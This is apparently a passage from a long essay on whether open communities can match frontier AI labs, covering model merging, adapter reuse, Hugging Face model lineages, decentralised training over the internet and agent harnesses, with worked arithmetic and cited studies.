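Some parts of AI development are close to Brooks's wheat field. In machine learning, a kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel) is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on a particular kind of chip. The correct answer is known and anyone with the chip can time the program, so a hundred people can independently try to write a faster one. The project keeps the fastest version that gives the right answers. Modules have real option value here, and a maintainer can reject most bad attempts automatically.

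Work on tools for agents is also easy to divide among contributors. One person can write a connection to a calendar while another writes one to a database, if both follow the same protocol. Evaluations, the tests that developers use to compare models, can be divided in the same way. A thousand specialists can each write ten hard questions in their own subject, whereas no single laboratory employs experts in every subject. Someone still has to check the questions, but one bad question does little harm to the rest.

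Work on training data is harder to divide. Volunteers can collect and clean texts separately, but the value of one collection depends on what else the model learns from. Adding more computer code may improve a model's reasoning, or it may displace data that would have helped more. Researchers can test mixtures on small models, and outsiders can run many of these tests, but the best mixture for a small model may not be the best for a large one.

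A single large training run can hardly be divided among independent contributors. Thousands of chips can share the arithmetic, but each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, and the design, data and training settings all affect each other. A run is also too expensive to repeat often. At the $1.4 billion estimated earlier for a frontier model, five attempts would cost $7 billion. With only one attempt there is nothing to choose from, so the expected gain from picking the best attempt, Q(1), is zero.

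Contributors can still make a training run shorter and cheaper. If better kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chips, make training 25% faster, a five-month run takes four months, no matter who owns the chips. Contributors can therefore speed up the training of a frontier model even if they can't train one themselves. To build a model the way they build Linux, they would have to train separate pieces and then combine them.

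## Whether trained models can be combined like code

The machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel has argued that communities should build models much as they build software. In *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*, Raffel (2023) complained that developers never update pretrained models, the general models that other people adapt. People use such a model as it is until somebody trains a better one. If Python's developers had frozen the language after its first release, it would still lack Unicode, Boolean variables and thousands of bug fixes.

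Raffel recognised that models lack most of what makes this possible for code. A patch to a program may be five lines long, but ordinary training changes every weight, so a contributor would have to send the whole model. Two people who train separate copies need a way to merge their changes. Maintainers then need tests to decide whether to accept the result, and that decision is hard when a change improves a model's French and slightly worsens its arithmetic. Raffel also wanted models to have version numbers, as software does. A patch release would alter few weights and guarantee no significant loss on the tasks the model supports, while a major release could replace everything.

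### Averaging weights

The simplest way to merge models of the same design is to average them, weight by weight. A more flexible method, which Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues published in 2023, starts from the model that all the others descend from. Let θ₀ be the weights of this shared model and θᵢ the weights of the i-th fine-tuned copy. The difference θᵢ − θ₀, known as a task vector, records what fine-tuning changed. The merged model is

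θ = θ₀ + λΣ(θᵢ − θ₀)

where λ controls how strongly to apply the changes. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the shared model, 0.54 in a copy trained on mathematics and 0.48 in a copy trained on French. The changes are +0.04 and −0.02, so the merged weight is 0.52 if λ is 1. If λ is one half, it is 0.51, the plain average of the two copies. Subtracting a task vector instead of adding it can make a model lose a skill.

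Merging's success is surprising because the weights in a network depend on each other, but the formula treats each one separately. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) says the reasons merging works are poorly understood. Researchers do know that its success depends heavily on the models having a common ancestor.

### Why ancestry matters

A very small network shows what goes wrong without one. The function relu(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A network with two hidden units can use it to compute

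f(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x)

which always equals x. If x is 3, the result is 3 − 0, and if x is −3, it is 0 − 3. Now make a copy in which the two hidden units have changed places. The copy adds up the same two terms in the opposite order, so it also returns x. But the average of the two networks returns zero for every input.

| | Weights into the two units | Weights out of them |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
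| Swapped copy | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Average | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Real networks have far more possible orderings. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026), a network with L hidden layers of n units each has (n!)^L orderings that compute exactly the same thing. For a single layer of 1,000 units, that number has more than 2,500 digits. Two networks trained from different random starting points will almost certainly order their units differently, even if they run the same code and learn from the same data. Fine-tuned copies of one model avoid this problem because each unit mostly keeps the role it had in the original model.

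Fine-tuned copies also stay close together. Song and Zheng give a limit on the damage from averaging two trained models. The loss of the average exceeds the mean loss of its parents by at most

(β/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. If the models are twice as far apart, the possible damage is four times as great. This is only an upper limit, and some distant models may merge well.

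Researchers can try to match up the units of unrelated networks before averaging them. Song and Zheng describe methods that match units by comparing what they respond to, though some mismatch often remains. The networks still need the same shape, which rules out averaging Kimi K3 with Olmo 3. Models with different shapes can work together by exchanging text, but a contributor can't take a skill out of one and add it to the other's weights.

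### Soups and conflicting changes

In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues averaged many fine-tuned copies of one model and called the result a model soup. Their most successful method ranked the copies by score, added them to the average one at a time, and kept each one only if it improved the soup.

One of the best recent soups combined models from several makers. In *Souper-Model*, Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues (2025) took four models with 70 billion weights each, all descended from Meta's Llama 3, and tested how well they called software tools. The best model scored 78.6%, but an equal average of all four scored only 68.3%. The researchers then looked for parts of the test where success on one did not predict success on another, chose the best model for each part, and tried different proportions in steps of a tenth. A mixture of three models in the proportions 5:3:2 scored 80.7%. It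 included the model with the lowest overall score, 54.5%, so a model that does poorly overall may still improve a mixture.

However, an equal average of the same three models scored 78.4%, slightly less than the best parent, so the entire gain over that parent came from adjusting the proportions. Maiti and colleagues had no separate practice questions, so they adjusted the proportions using scores from the same test they reported. They found no significant decline on unrelated tests, but some of the two-point gain may still come from fitting the mixture to the test questions.

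Another approach tries to resolve conflicting changes before merging. If fine-tuning raises a weight in one copy and lowers it in another, averaging the copies partly cancels both changes. A 2023 method called TIES-Merging first discards the smallest changes in each copy. For each remaining weight, it then picks the dominant direction and averages only the changes in that direction. If three copies change a weight by +0.04, +0.03 and −0.02, TIES-Merging discards the negative change and uses +0.035, whereas a plain average gives about +0.017.

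TIES has done badly on recent language models. When Maiti and colleagues used it to merge three 8-billion-weight models, the merged model scored 43.8% on calling tools, compared with 72.4% for the best of the originals. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, it scored 8.5%, compared with about 34% for the originals.

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested merging more broadly in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. They took four base models from the Llama and Qwen families and merged random selections from twelve public fine-tuned copies of each. Across 16 benchmarks, only a quarter of the individual copies beat their own base model. But adding up the task vectors of all twelve copies produced a model that beat the base in all four cases, by an average of one percentage point, and beat the best individual copy in three. TIES gained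 about a tenth of a point over the base. The harmful side effects of fine-tuning probably differ between copies and partly cancel out, while some of the useful changes point in the same direction.

This is good evidence that strangers' work can add up without coordination, but the gain is small. Switching from Llama 3.1 8B to the newer Qwen3 8B raised the average score by 1.9 points, slightly more than merging all twelve copies of the Llama model did.

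More copies would not help much. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, found that most of the benefit comes from the first few models and that gains shrink roughly as 1/k, where k is the number merged. In a simple version of their law, the loss is

L(k) = L_min + A/k

where L_min is a floor that depends on the size of the base model. Going from one model to two removes half of the loss above the floor. Going from ten to twenty removes only another 5% of the original amount. A larger base model lowers the floor itself.

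### Searching for a recipe

A program can also choose the proportions. In 2024 Takuya Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, used evolutionary search, in which a program tried a batch of merging recipes, tested each resulting model, and made the next batch similar to the best recipes. They merged a Japanese language model with two models trained to do mathematics in English, all descended from the same 7-billion-weight model. The best parent answered 30% of mathematics questions in Japanese correctly, and the merged model answered 52%.

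This is a much larger gain than in the tool-calling experiment, probably because the parents had such different skills. One was good at Japanese, the others at mathematics, and the questions required both. The merged model outperformed all its parents on a useful task, so merging can do more than preserve existing scores. But the search needed a test with known answers, and somebody had already paid to train a model in each skill.

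### Experts joined by a router

Averaging puts every skill into the same set of weights. Another approach keeps the separately trained parts intact and has the model select among them. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In a mixture of experts, a layer has several feed-forward parts, called experts, and a small router that sets how much each expert contributes for a given token. Developers normally train the experts together, and the experts don't correspond to subjects such as law or chemistry.

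Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, instead trained experts for mathematics, programming, tool use and safety independently. Their method, BAR, works as follows:

1. Take a finished model and freeze a copy of its feed-forward parts, to preserve what it can already do.
2. For each subject, train a new expert alongside the frozen one.
3. Put all the experts into one model, and average any shared layers that changed during training.
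4. Train only the router, using 5% of the examples from the later stages of training.

They started from a 7-billion-weight model based on Olmo 2 and compared BAR with other ways of adding the same four subjects. The scores are averages over seven categories of test. "Extra study" means a long round of training on mathematical texts and code, before the model is trained to follow instructions.

| Method | Score |
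|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.3 |
| Averaging separate models, with extra study | 6.5 |
| Averaging separate models, without extra study | 36.9 |
| Branch-Train-MiX, a 2024 method that joins fully separate models with a router | 46.7 |
| Retraining on everything together, without extra study | 47.8 |
| BAR | 49.1 |
| Retraining on everything together, with extra study | 50.5 |

The score of 6.5 shows that averaging models doesn't always work, even when they were trained from the same starting model. Further training had apparently moved these models so far apart that their average barely worked. BAR avoided this problem and came within 1.4 points of full retraining overall, although it did considerably worse at programming, scoring 49.9 compared with 59.6.

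BAR also comes closest to Raffel's patch release. When Morrison and colleagues replaced an older programming expert with a better one, the programming score rose from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category changed by more than two points. They had to retrain only that expert and the router. With an ordinary model, they would have had to repeat the training for every subject.

The experiment is weaker evidence that strangers could combine models they trained separately, because one team trained all the experts from the same starting model with compatible methods. Each new subject also makes the model larger. Running fewer experts saves computation, but the score fell from 48.2 with four of the five experts active to 38.8 with two. To switch to a better starting model, the developers would have to retrain every expert.

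*FlexOlmo* (2025) applies a similar design to organisations that want to contribute without pooling their data. Each organisation trains an expert beside a frozen public model. The router stores a list of numbers for each expert and compares it with the token being processed. Deleting the list removes the expert. Contributors never train their experts together, so the router may choose badly between them. FlexOlmo tries to correct for this with a small penalty on each independently trained expert.

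### Adapters from strangers

Most people who share improvements to language models don't train whole experts. They use LoRA, a method from 2021 that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. If W is a table of weights with n rows and m columns, the adapted table is

W′ = W + sBA

where B has n rows and r columns, A has r rows and m columns, and s is a scaling factor. The number r is small, often 16 or so. A table with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights, but its adapter at r = 16 has only 131,072, or 0.8% as many. This largely solves Raffel's problem of sending changes, and people have uploaded hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters to Hugging Face.

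Raffel later helped test whether this collection is useful to anyone else. In *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) gathered 958 adapters that strangers had made for the same Llama model and tried to use them on 62 new tasks, with 100 examples of each. They also trained a new adapter for each task on those examples, which anyone with the examples could do. The table gives average accuracy.

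| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama with no adapter | 46.7% |
| Average of all 958 adapters | 49.5% |
| New adapter alone | 65.7% |
| New adapter merged with 30 selected adapters | 67.5% |
| New adapter merged with 30 adapters full of random numbers | 67.2% |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence against the idea of a common store of skills. Merging in strangers' adapters improved on the new adapter alone by 1.8 points, but merging in random numbers helped almost as much. Liu and colleagues suspect that merging mainly kept the new adapter from fitting its few examples too closely.

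Skills can still transfer from one task to another. When Liu and colleagues replaced the adapters made by strangers with ones they had trained on the other tasks in the study, results consistently improved. As they removed the most closely related adapters, the advantage shrank until the rest were no more useful than random numbers. So a large collection may help if it contains a close match and the user can find it. Programmers usually find a library by reading a description of what it does, but many public adapters come with little information about their training.

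### Family trees on Hugging Face

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), the largest study of how models descend from each other, examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One family began with IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 18 direct descendants, and grew to 147 models over five generations. A few other families reached nearly 40 generations.

Laufer and colleagues treated each model's description, including its task, languages and licence, as its genes. Models in the same family had more in common than random pairs, and two models with the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. If changes were random, models would resemble their parent more than their siblings, so people must tend to make the same sorts of changes. Descendants often list fewer languages than their parents, for example, and drift towards English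 only. The study did not examine weights, so it is better evidence of what people use models for than of how much the models improved.

Licences changed in 15% of 320,065 links between parent and child models, mostly from restrictive terms, such as those for Google's Gemma models, to permissive ones such as Apache 2.0. Some of these developers probably had no right to relax the terms, so anyone who builds on their models may be breaking the original licence without knowing it. Documentation also gets worse with each generation. A child's description is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derived models have descriptions that include automatically generated text.

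These family trees differ from the history of an open-source project mainly in that their branches rarely rejoin. An improvement to a descendant of Granite reaches only people who use that version or build on it. Merging could bring branches back together, but Laufer and colleagues found it much rarer than fine-tuning. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a sample of the most popular models, merged models' share of downloads fell from 3.8% in 2023 to 1.3% in 2025. Merging had not become the normal way to build a widely used model, although the number of merges may not have fallen.

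Volunteers have become much more important in getting models to users, which is useful work, but it doesn't produce new base models for others to adapt. Longpre and colleagues found that, in the same sample, the share of downloads going to companies' models fell from 69% in 2022 and earlier to 37% in 2025, while the share going to individual users' models rose to 39%. But many popular uploads are adapted or compressed versions of models that companies trained. Three groups that mostly repackage models accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models.

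Companies train most of the important ancestor models. The model with the most children in Laufer and colleagues' data was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs. Models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen group together received 14% of recent downloads in Longpre and colleagues' study. In December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) listed Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the strongest open-weight model and Amazon's Ergo as the strongest from the United States.

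### The need for a strong base

Merging has worked best when each parent was already good at something the others lacked. In BAR, the combined model scored 56.2 in mathematics, almost the same as the 55.8 of the mathematics expert alone. The Japanese experiment combined skills in a new way, but the parents already had those skills separately. None of these results shows that a community can start with a weak model and reach the frontier by merging.

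A new base model can also make earlier contributions obsolete. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and the weights of K3.1 Pro in November. Somebody who trained an adapter for K3 in September would probably have had to retrain it two months later to benefit from K3.1 Pro. Contributors can keep their training examples and tests, which may stay useful longer than the weights they trained.

Companies can use the same methods, often under better conditions. Maiti and colleagues note that Meta averaged models while making Llama 3 and that the Canadian company Cohere merged specialised models in its training. Teams inside one company can agree on a starting model, use compatible training methods and document what each specialised model does. They can also merge work into a base model that outsiders never see. Research on merging is therefore more likely to speed up the leading laboratories than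 to let a community overtake them.

A community could avoid depending on a company's releases by training its own base model. Its members might still use averaging, but they would have to average their copies repeatedly during training, before the copies became too different.

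## Whether scattered computers can train a leading model

In decentralised training, computers in many places, often with many owners, train one model over ordinary internet connections. Volunteers have trained small models this way. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) reports that one community took 22 days on consumer hardware to finish a training run that would have taken a standard eight-chip server over three months. If decentralised training worked for large models, a community could make its own base model without renting a data centre. The main obstacle is the amount of data the computers have to send each other.

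### Why ordinary connections are too slow

The usual way to split training across machines is data parallelism. Each machine holds a copy of the model and works on its own part of the data. At every step it calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each weight. The machines average their gradients and all make the same change, so the copies stay identical. This works in a data centre, where the links between machines carry hundreds of gigabits a second. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, thousands of times less.

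Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what this would mean for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million takes about 235,000 updates. If each machine sends and receives a 32-bit number for every weight, one update takes

2 × 671 × 10⁹ × 32 / (60 × 10⁶) ≈ 716,000 seconds

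or about eight days. All the updates would take about 5,000 years, even if the calculations themselves took no time. To exchange an update within ten minutes, the model could have no more than about 600 million weights.

Home computers also go offline without warning. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) explains that standard training software waits for every machine at every step, so one departure stops the rest. Even in a data centre, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 405B, and recovered by restarting from saved copies of the model. A network whose computers leave every few minutes would spend most of its time restarting.

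### Exchanging less, and less often

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Each of k machines copies the shared weights θ and trains alone for many steps on its own data, ending with weights θᵢ. The machines then exchange only the total change and average it:

Δ = (1/k) Σ(θ − θᵢ)

A second training rule uses Δ to update the shared weights, and every machine starts the next round from the updated weights. This is model merging, repeated throughout training. Douillard and colleagues let machines train separately for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality, which cuts traffic 500-fold. That would reduce the 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example to ten.

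The loss grows with the number of machines, because copies of the model that train separately pull the weights in different directions. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one node to eight did as much harm as dividing the training compute by 1.5. (A node can be one computer or a whole cluster.) If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, a network of 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much compute as a data centre to make an equally good model. Nobody has tested this with close to 10,000 nodes, so the sixfold figure is only a rough guide.

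Machines can also send less precise numbers. Prime Intellect, a company that organises decentralised training, did this for its model INTELLECT-1. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how each machine sorted its changes into 256 buckets and sent the bucket numbers, which take 8 bits each instead of 32. The machines also exchanged changes only every 100 steps, and the two savings together reduced traffic 400-fold. Using buckets introduces rounding error, which the system limited by doing the additions at full precision.

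A third saving is to send only the largest changes. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, divided the changes into blocks of 4,096 and sent the 64 largest from each block. Each took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block needed 896 bits instead of 131,072, or 146 times fewer. Each machine stored the changes it had not sent, more than 98% of them in each round, and added 95% of their value to the next round's changes. Small but persistent changes are therefore sent eventually. If the cut-off is 1.0 and a weight changes by 0.4 every round, the machine has 0.4 stored after the first round and 0.78 after the second. In the third round the total reaches 1.14 and the machine sends it.

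If their savings simply multiplied, taking 500 local steps, using 4-bit numbers and sending a quarter of the changes would cut Epoch AI's 5,000 years to about four months. But these methods might interfere with each other, and *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that most existing systems address a single concern. Better methods are also possible. *SPICE* (2026) reports that when bandwidth is tight, machines train a better model if they exchange fewer numbers with more partners. This also limited the loss of quality as the number of copies grew, so the sixfold penalty may be too pessimistic.

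### Splitting the model across machines

All these methods require each participant to hold the whole model. At two bytes per weight, a 671-billion-weight model takes up 1.3 terabytes, about forty times the memory of the best gaming graphics card. The alternative, called pipeline parallelism, is to give each machine a few of the model's layers. One machine runs the first layers and sends its results, known as activations, to a machine that holds the next layers. Corrections then travel back along the same route.

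Another company, Pluralis Research, trained its model Pluralis-8B this way in May and June 2026. Pluralis split the model's 32 layers into seven stages and put copies of each stage on several machines. Uncompressed, the activations passed between two stages for a text of 4,096 tokens came to 5,120 numbers per token, or 671 million bits in total, which would take over three seconds to send on a 200-megabit connection. Avraham and colleagues reduced this 100-fold by building the layers so that all their outputs were combinations of about 50 fixed patterns. A machine then had to send only about 50 numbers per token, from which the next machine could reconstruct all 5,120 exactly.

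The compression loses no information in transit, but it restricts what the layers can compute. One model had 8.6 billion weights instead of 12 billion as a result. Avraham and colleagues found no harm from the restriction in their experiments on smaller models.

The machines that shared a stage also had to keep their copies of its weights similar. Every 20 steps, they averaged a random 5% of those weights while training continued. For example, a machine might send a weight of 0.50 and train its own copy to 0.51 before the average came back as 0.52. It would then add the 0.02 difference between the average and the value it had sent, and continue from 0.53. This preserved the 0.01 change from training during the wait.

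A pipeline runs only as fast as its slowest stage. Pluralis-8B processed about 170,000 tokens a second, which was 63% of a data centre's efficiency for the chips involved. Slow connections should matter less for larger models. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the traffic between stages but roughly quadruples the calculation, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

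### Sharing out reinforcement learning

After a model has learned from text, developers usually improve it with reinforcement learning, which needs much less communication between computers. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Scattered computers can generate the attempts independently. They have to download the model's updated weights from time to time, but they send back only text. They can work with weights that are two to five updates old, so they don't have to stop for every download.

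Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 is the largest run of this kind that Epoch AI found. More than 800 nodes helped improve QwQ-32B, which Alibaba's Qwen group had already trained. The nodes that wrote attempts used four times as much compute as the ones that updated the weights, so scattered machines did most of the computing. The system wasted some compute because the updating machines had to rerun old attempts through the current weights, and because it discarded groups of attempts that gave no useful signal.

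This method suits a community that has problems a computer can mark and already has a good base model, since the method doesn't produce one. Prime Intellect trained the successor, INTELLECT-3, on a larger scale but in a centralised setting, which suggests that a data centre was still more practical for a company with access to one.

### What the runs have produced

The table compares four runs that trained a model from scratch. The compute for Consilience and Covenant-72B comes from the usual formula of six operations per weight per token.

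| Model | Weights | Tokens | Participants | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 30 approved providers, up to 14 nodes at once | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70, up to 20 at once | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 contributed machines, about 60 at once | 3.1 × 10²² |

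Covenant-72B is the most impressive of these. Its participants alternated between 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication, so they were training 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1 was a seventh of the size, and its machines were training only about 82% of the time in a comparable arrangement. Slow connections are therefore a much smaller problem than Epoch AI's figure of 5,000 years suggests.

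Lidin and colleagues also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%. Consilience, the model from the first run on Nous Research's network, scored 24.2%, no better than chance.

Llama 2 came out in July 2023, though, so Covenant-72B caught up with a model more than two and a half years old. It probably also had better training data than Meta used in 2023, which would hide some of the loss in quality from training over the internet. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled.

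Avraham and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with Pluralis-8B. They trained a second copy on a cluster of identical machines, with the same compression, for nearly half as many steps. The volunteers' model had a slightly higher loss than the copy. Since both used the compression, this shows that unreliable and unequal machines harmed the model little, but not how much the compression harmed it.

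### Who takes part

Volunteers in the larger runs are rarely people with gaming computers. Covenant-72B required each participant to have at least eight NVIDIA B200s, data-centre chips that together cost several hundred thousand dollars, and rewarded participants through Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network. Pluralis came closer to using home computers, since it admitted consumer graphics cards and one similar professional card. But it required 80 gigabytes of RAM, and the median machine had 504, so many contributors were probably running servers.

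Pluralis had more offers than it could use. Requests came from 612 internet addresses, and the network admitted 208 of them. Most refusals happened because it was already at its limit of 60 contributors. Adding machines would not simply have made training faster, because copies of a stage are more likely to drift apart when there are more of them. This resembles Brooks's law, although the problem grows much more slowly as machines are added.

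Strangers can also send useless or harmful updates. In the Covenant-72B run, a validator tested how much each participant's update improved the model. It penalised any update that helped more with other data than with the data assigned to that participant, which suggested copying. On average, 24 participants submitted updates each round and 17 had theirs accepted. Pluralis instead used a central server to check that each machine ran unmodified software and to assign it to a stage.

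The organisers therefore remained in charge. Pluralis ran the first 5,000 steps alone and always ran the first and last stages on its own machines. Those two stages had about 30% of the network's computing capacity, and Pluralis also kept four machines in each of the other stages. The company chose the data and the design. Contributors supplied chips, so these projects are less like Linux, whose contributors can change the software they are building.

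Other projects have aimed for wider participation. CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1* is a 657-million-weight model that its developer released in 2026 for anybody to help train. Its weights were random at release, so it can't produce sensible text until people train it. It is about a thirteenth the size of Pluralis-8B, so home computers could plausibly train it, but it is thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

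Through *Project Tapestry*, the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, wants countries and universities to train a shared model without handing over their data. Each participant trains on its own data and shares only the model's weights. In the first tests, completed in September 2026, four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained models together. When the researchers merged the weights half as many times but kept the total training the same, the result was about a third worse.

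This is a much bigger loss than DiLoCo's experiments would suggest. The sites' different data and very unequal equipment may explain it. The Indian site finished its data first and merged only a couple of updates from its Australian partner. Tapestry most wants to attract institutions with unusual data, so it can't avoid this difficulty by choosing more similar partners. The AI Alliance plans to adopt an existing open-weight model as its first base. It also plans to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026 and to attempt a frontier model from summer 2027, if it has enough money, data and compute.

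### Companies with many sites

Large companies can use the same methods to connect their own data centres. Epoch AI points out that a company may struggle to get 10 gigawatts of power in one place, but could divide a training run among ten one-gigawatt sites. Microsoft and Google are building connected sites. Each company owns its sites, equips them with similar chips and links them with dedicated fibre-optic cables, so it avoids most of the problems of slow connections, unreliable machines and dishonest participants.

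A huge training run spread over many places is therefore not evidence that communities can do the same. Research on decentralised training may help the laboratories more than it helps communities. The DiLoCo method came from Google DeepMind, and Epoch AI notes that such methods also help companies to reuse older chips and cope with failures. Companies might also use people's home computers for training, and the resulting model could still be closed. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train* (2026), Microsoft has described a system that would train AI on idle gaming PCs and could reward their owners.

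### Whether the networks can grow large enough

In December 2025 Epoch AI concluded that slow connections would probably not prevent a frontier-scale run. It was more doubtful that a network could gather enough chips. The largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest models, but they had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close after

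ln 1000 / ln 4 ≈ 5 years

Epoch AI estimates that decentralised training runs would take five and a half years to catch up, which would fit a gap of about 2,000-fold. That time depends much more on the growth rates than on the size of the gap. If decentralised runs grew only tenfold a year, catching up would take ten years.

The trend would also have to continue long after the networks had outgrown any obvious source of chips. Epoch AI compared the networks with Folding@home, which uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move. At its peak, Folding@home performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate, it would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly what it took to train GPT-4. The sixfold penalty for a very large network would reduce this to the equivalent of about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than the estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

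Bitcoin gives a higher estimate of how much computing power a scattered network could gather, because it pays people to contribute. Its miners race to solve numerical puzzles, and the winners receive new coins. In *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), Alexander Long of Pluralis used Bitcoin to argue that paid networks could outgrow any company. He estimated that it used about 17 gigawatts in 2022, some seventy times the power needed for the 350,000 chips that Meta was buying when he wrote. He reasoned that if more compute keeps producing better models, the largest network will have the best one, even if that network is inefficient.

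Electricity is a misleading measure here, because mining machines can't train models and AI chips cost far more per watt. Epoch AI valued Bitcoin's equipment at about $30 billion, enough to build roughly one gigawatt of AI data centre. At that rate, seventeen gigawatts would cost about $500 billion. One gigawatt could still train a model with about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than any frontier model had used.

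From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimated that decentralised runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, and that the fast growth could last three to six years. Epoch's own growth rate of 20-fold a year implies less time, because runs would be 50 times larger after 1.3 years and 5,000 times larger after 2.8. By then frontier models would have grown almost 100-fold, so decentralised training would reach its ceiling before it caught up, and even a network on Bitcoin's scale would be about a twentieth of the size needed.

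The runs of 2026 have fallen below the trend. Twentyfold growth from the top of Epoch AI's range would have produced a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by December. Covenant-72B, which was already under way when Epoch AI wrote, used about 4% of that, and Pluralis-8B was smaller still. One year is a short test, and a single large run could restore the trend, but for now the gap is probably growing.

Money may be a harder problem than engineering. Bitcoin miners can sell their coins at once, whereas people who train a model have nothing to sell until it is good enough to use. Pluralis offers contributors a share in the finished model. To protect the model's value, the company has designed a system in which nobody can extract the complete weights, so users have to pay the network. This might attract enough investment for a much larger training run, but the public could not download the model and build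 on it.

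## Whether agents built from open components outperform their parts

People who can't train a leading model can still build an AI agent around one, using parts other people made. The popularity of such agents doesn't show whether the added parts make the model more capable. Since 2025, researchers have tried to measure that effect, mostly by keeping the model the same and changing the parts around it.

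### What a harness can add

A harness can make up for some of a model's gaps by giving it a search engine to look up facts it never learned and a way to run code for arithmetic it might get wrong. The harness also controls the model's input at each step. When a conversation gets too long, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary, a process programmers call compaction.

Harnesses do these jobs in very different ways. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compares the source code of several open coding agents ("scaffold" is another word for harness). Aider gives the model no tools, while SWE-agent gives it 35. The small harness mini-SWE-agent keeps the whole conversation, while OpenHands condenses it. The user decides what happens next in Aider, and the model decides in OpenHands.

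A harness can also let the model try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, and a reliable checker recognises a correct answer, the chance of success within k independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent try has a 30% chance of success, five tries raise the chance of at least one success to 83%. Repeated tries suit programming because the harness can run a project's tests after each one.

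The gain shrinks quickly when the assumptions fail. If the checker wrongly accepts a fifth of bad answers and the harness stops at the first answer that passes, five tries succeed only 64% of the time. Tries may also fail for the same reason. A model that solves 40% of problems three times out of four, and never solves the rest, still averages 30% per try, but five tries raise its success rate only to 40%.

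Long tasks work against the harness. If a task takes 100 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds with probability

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

The agent would need each step to work about 99.9% of the time to finish the task nine times out of ten. If the harness checks every step, catches every error and has the model retry once, the whole task succeeds 99% of the time. If it catches only half of the errors, the task succeeds about 60% of the time. An agent made from many people's components therefore needs good checks between them, but often nobody is responsible for writing those checks.

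### The same model in different harnesses

The choice of harness used to matter a lot. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the harness, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet between 33.6% and 53.6%. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73.2% to 77.6%. The scores came from different publications, so the conditions probably varied too.

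An agent's score can also vary between identical runs, because the model may take a different route each time. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore compared changing the harness with rerunning the same one. They tested seven models in Claude Code, which is closed, and in two open harnesses, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 hardest tasks in a version of SWE-bench, changing the harness altered the results of a median of 13% of tasks. Repeating the run also altered 13%, while changing the model altered 26%.

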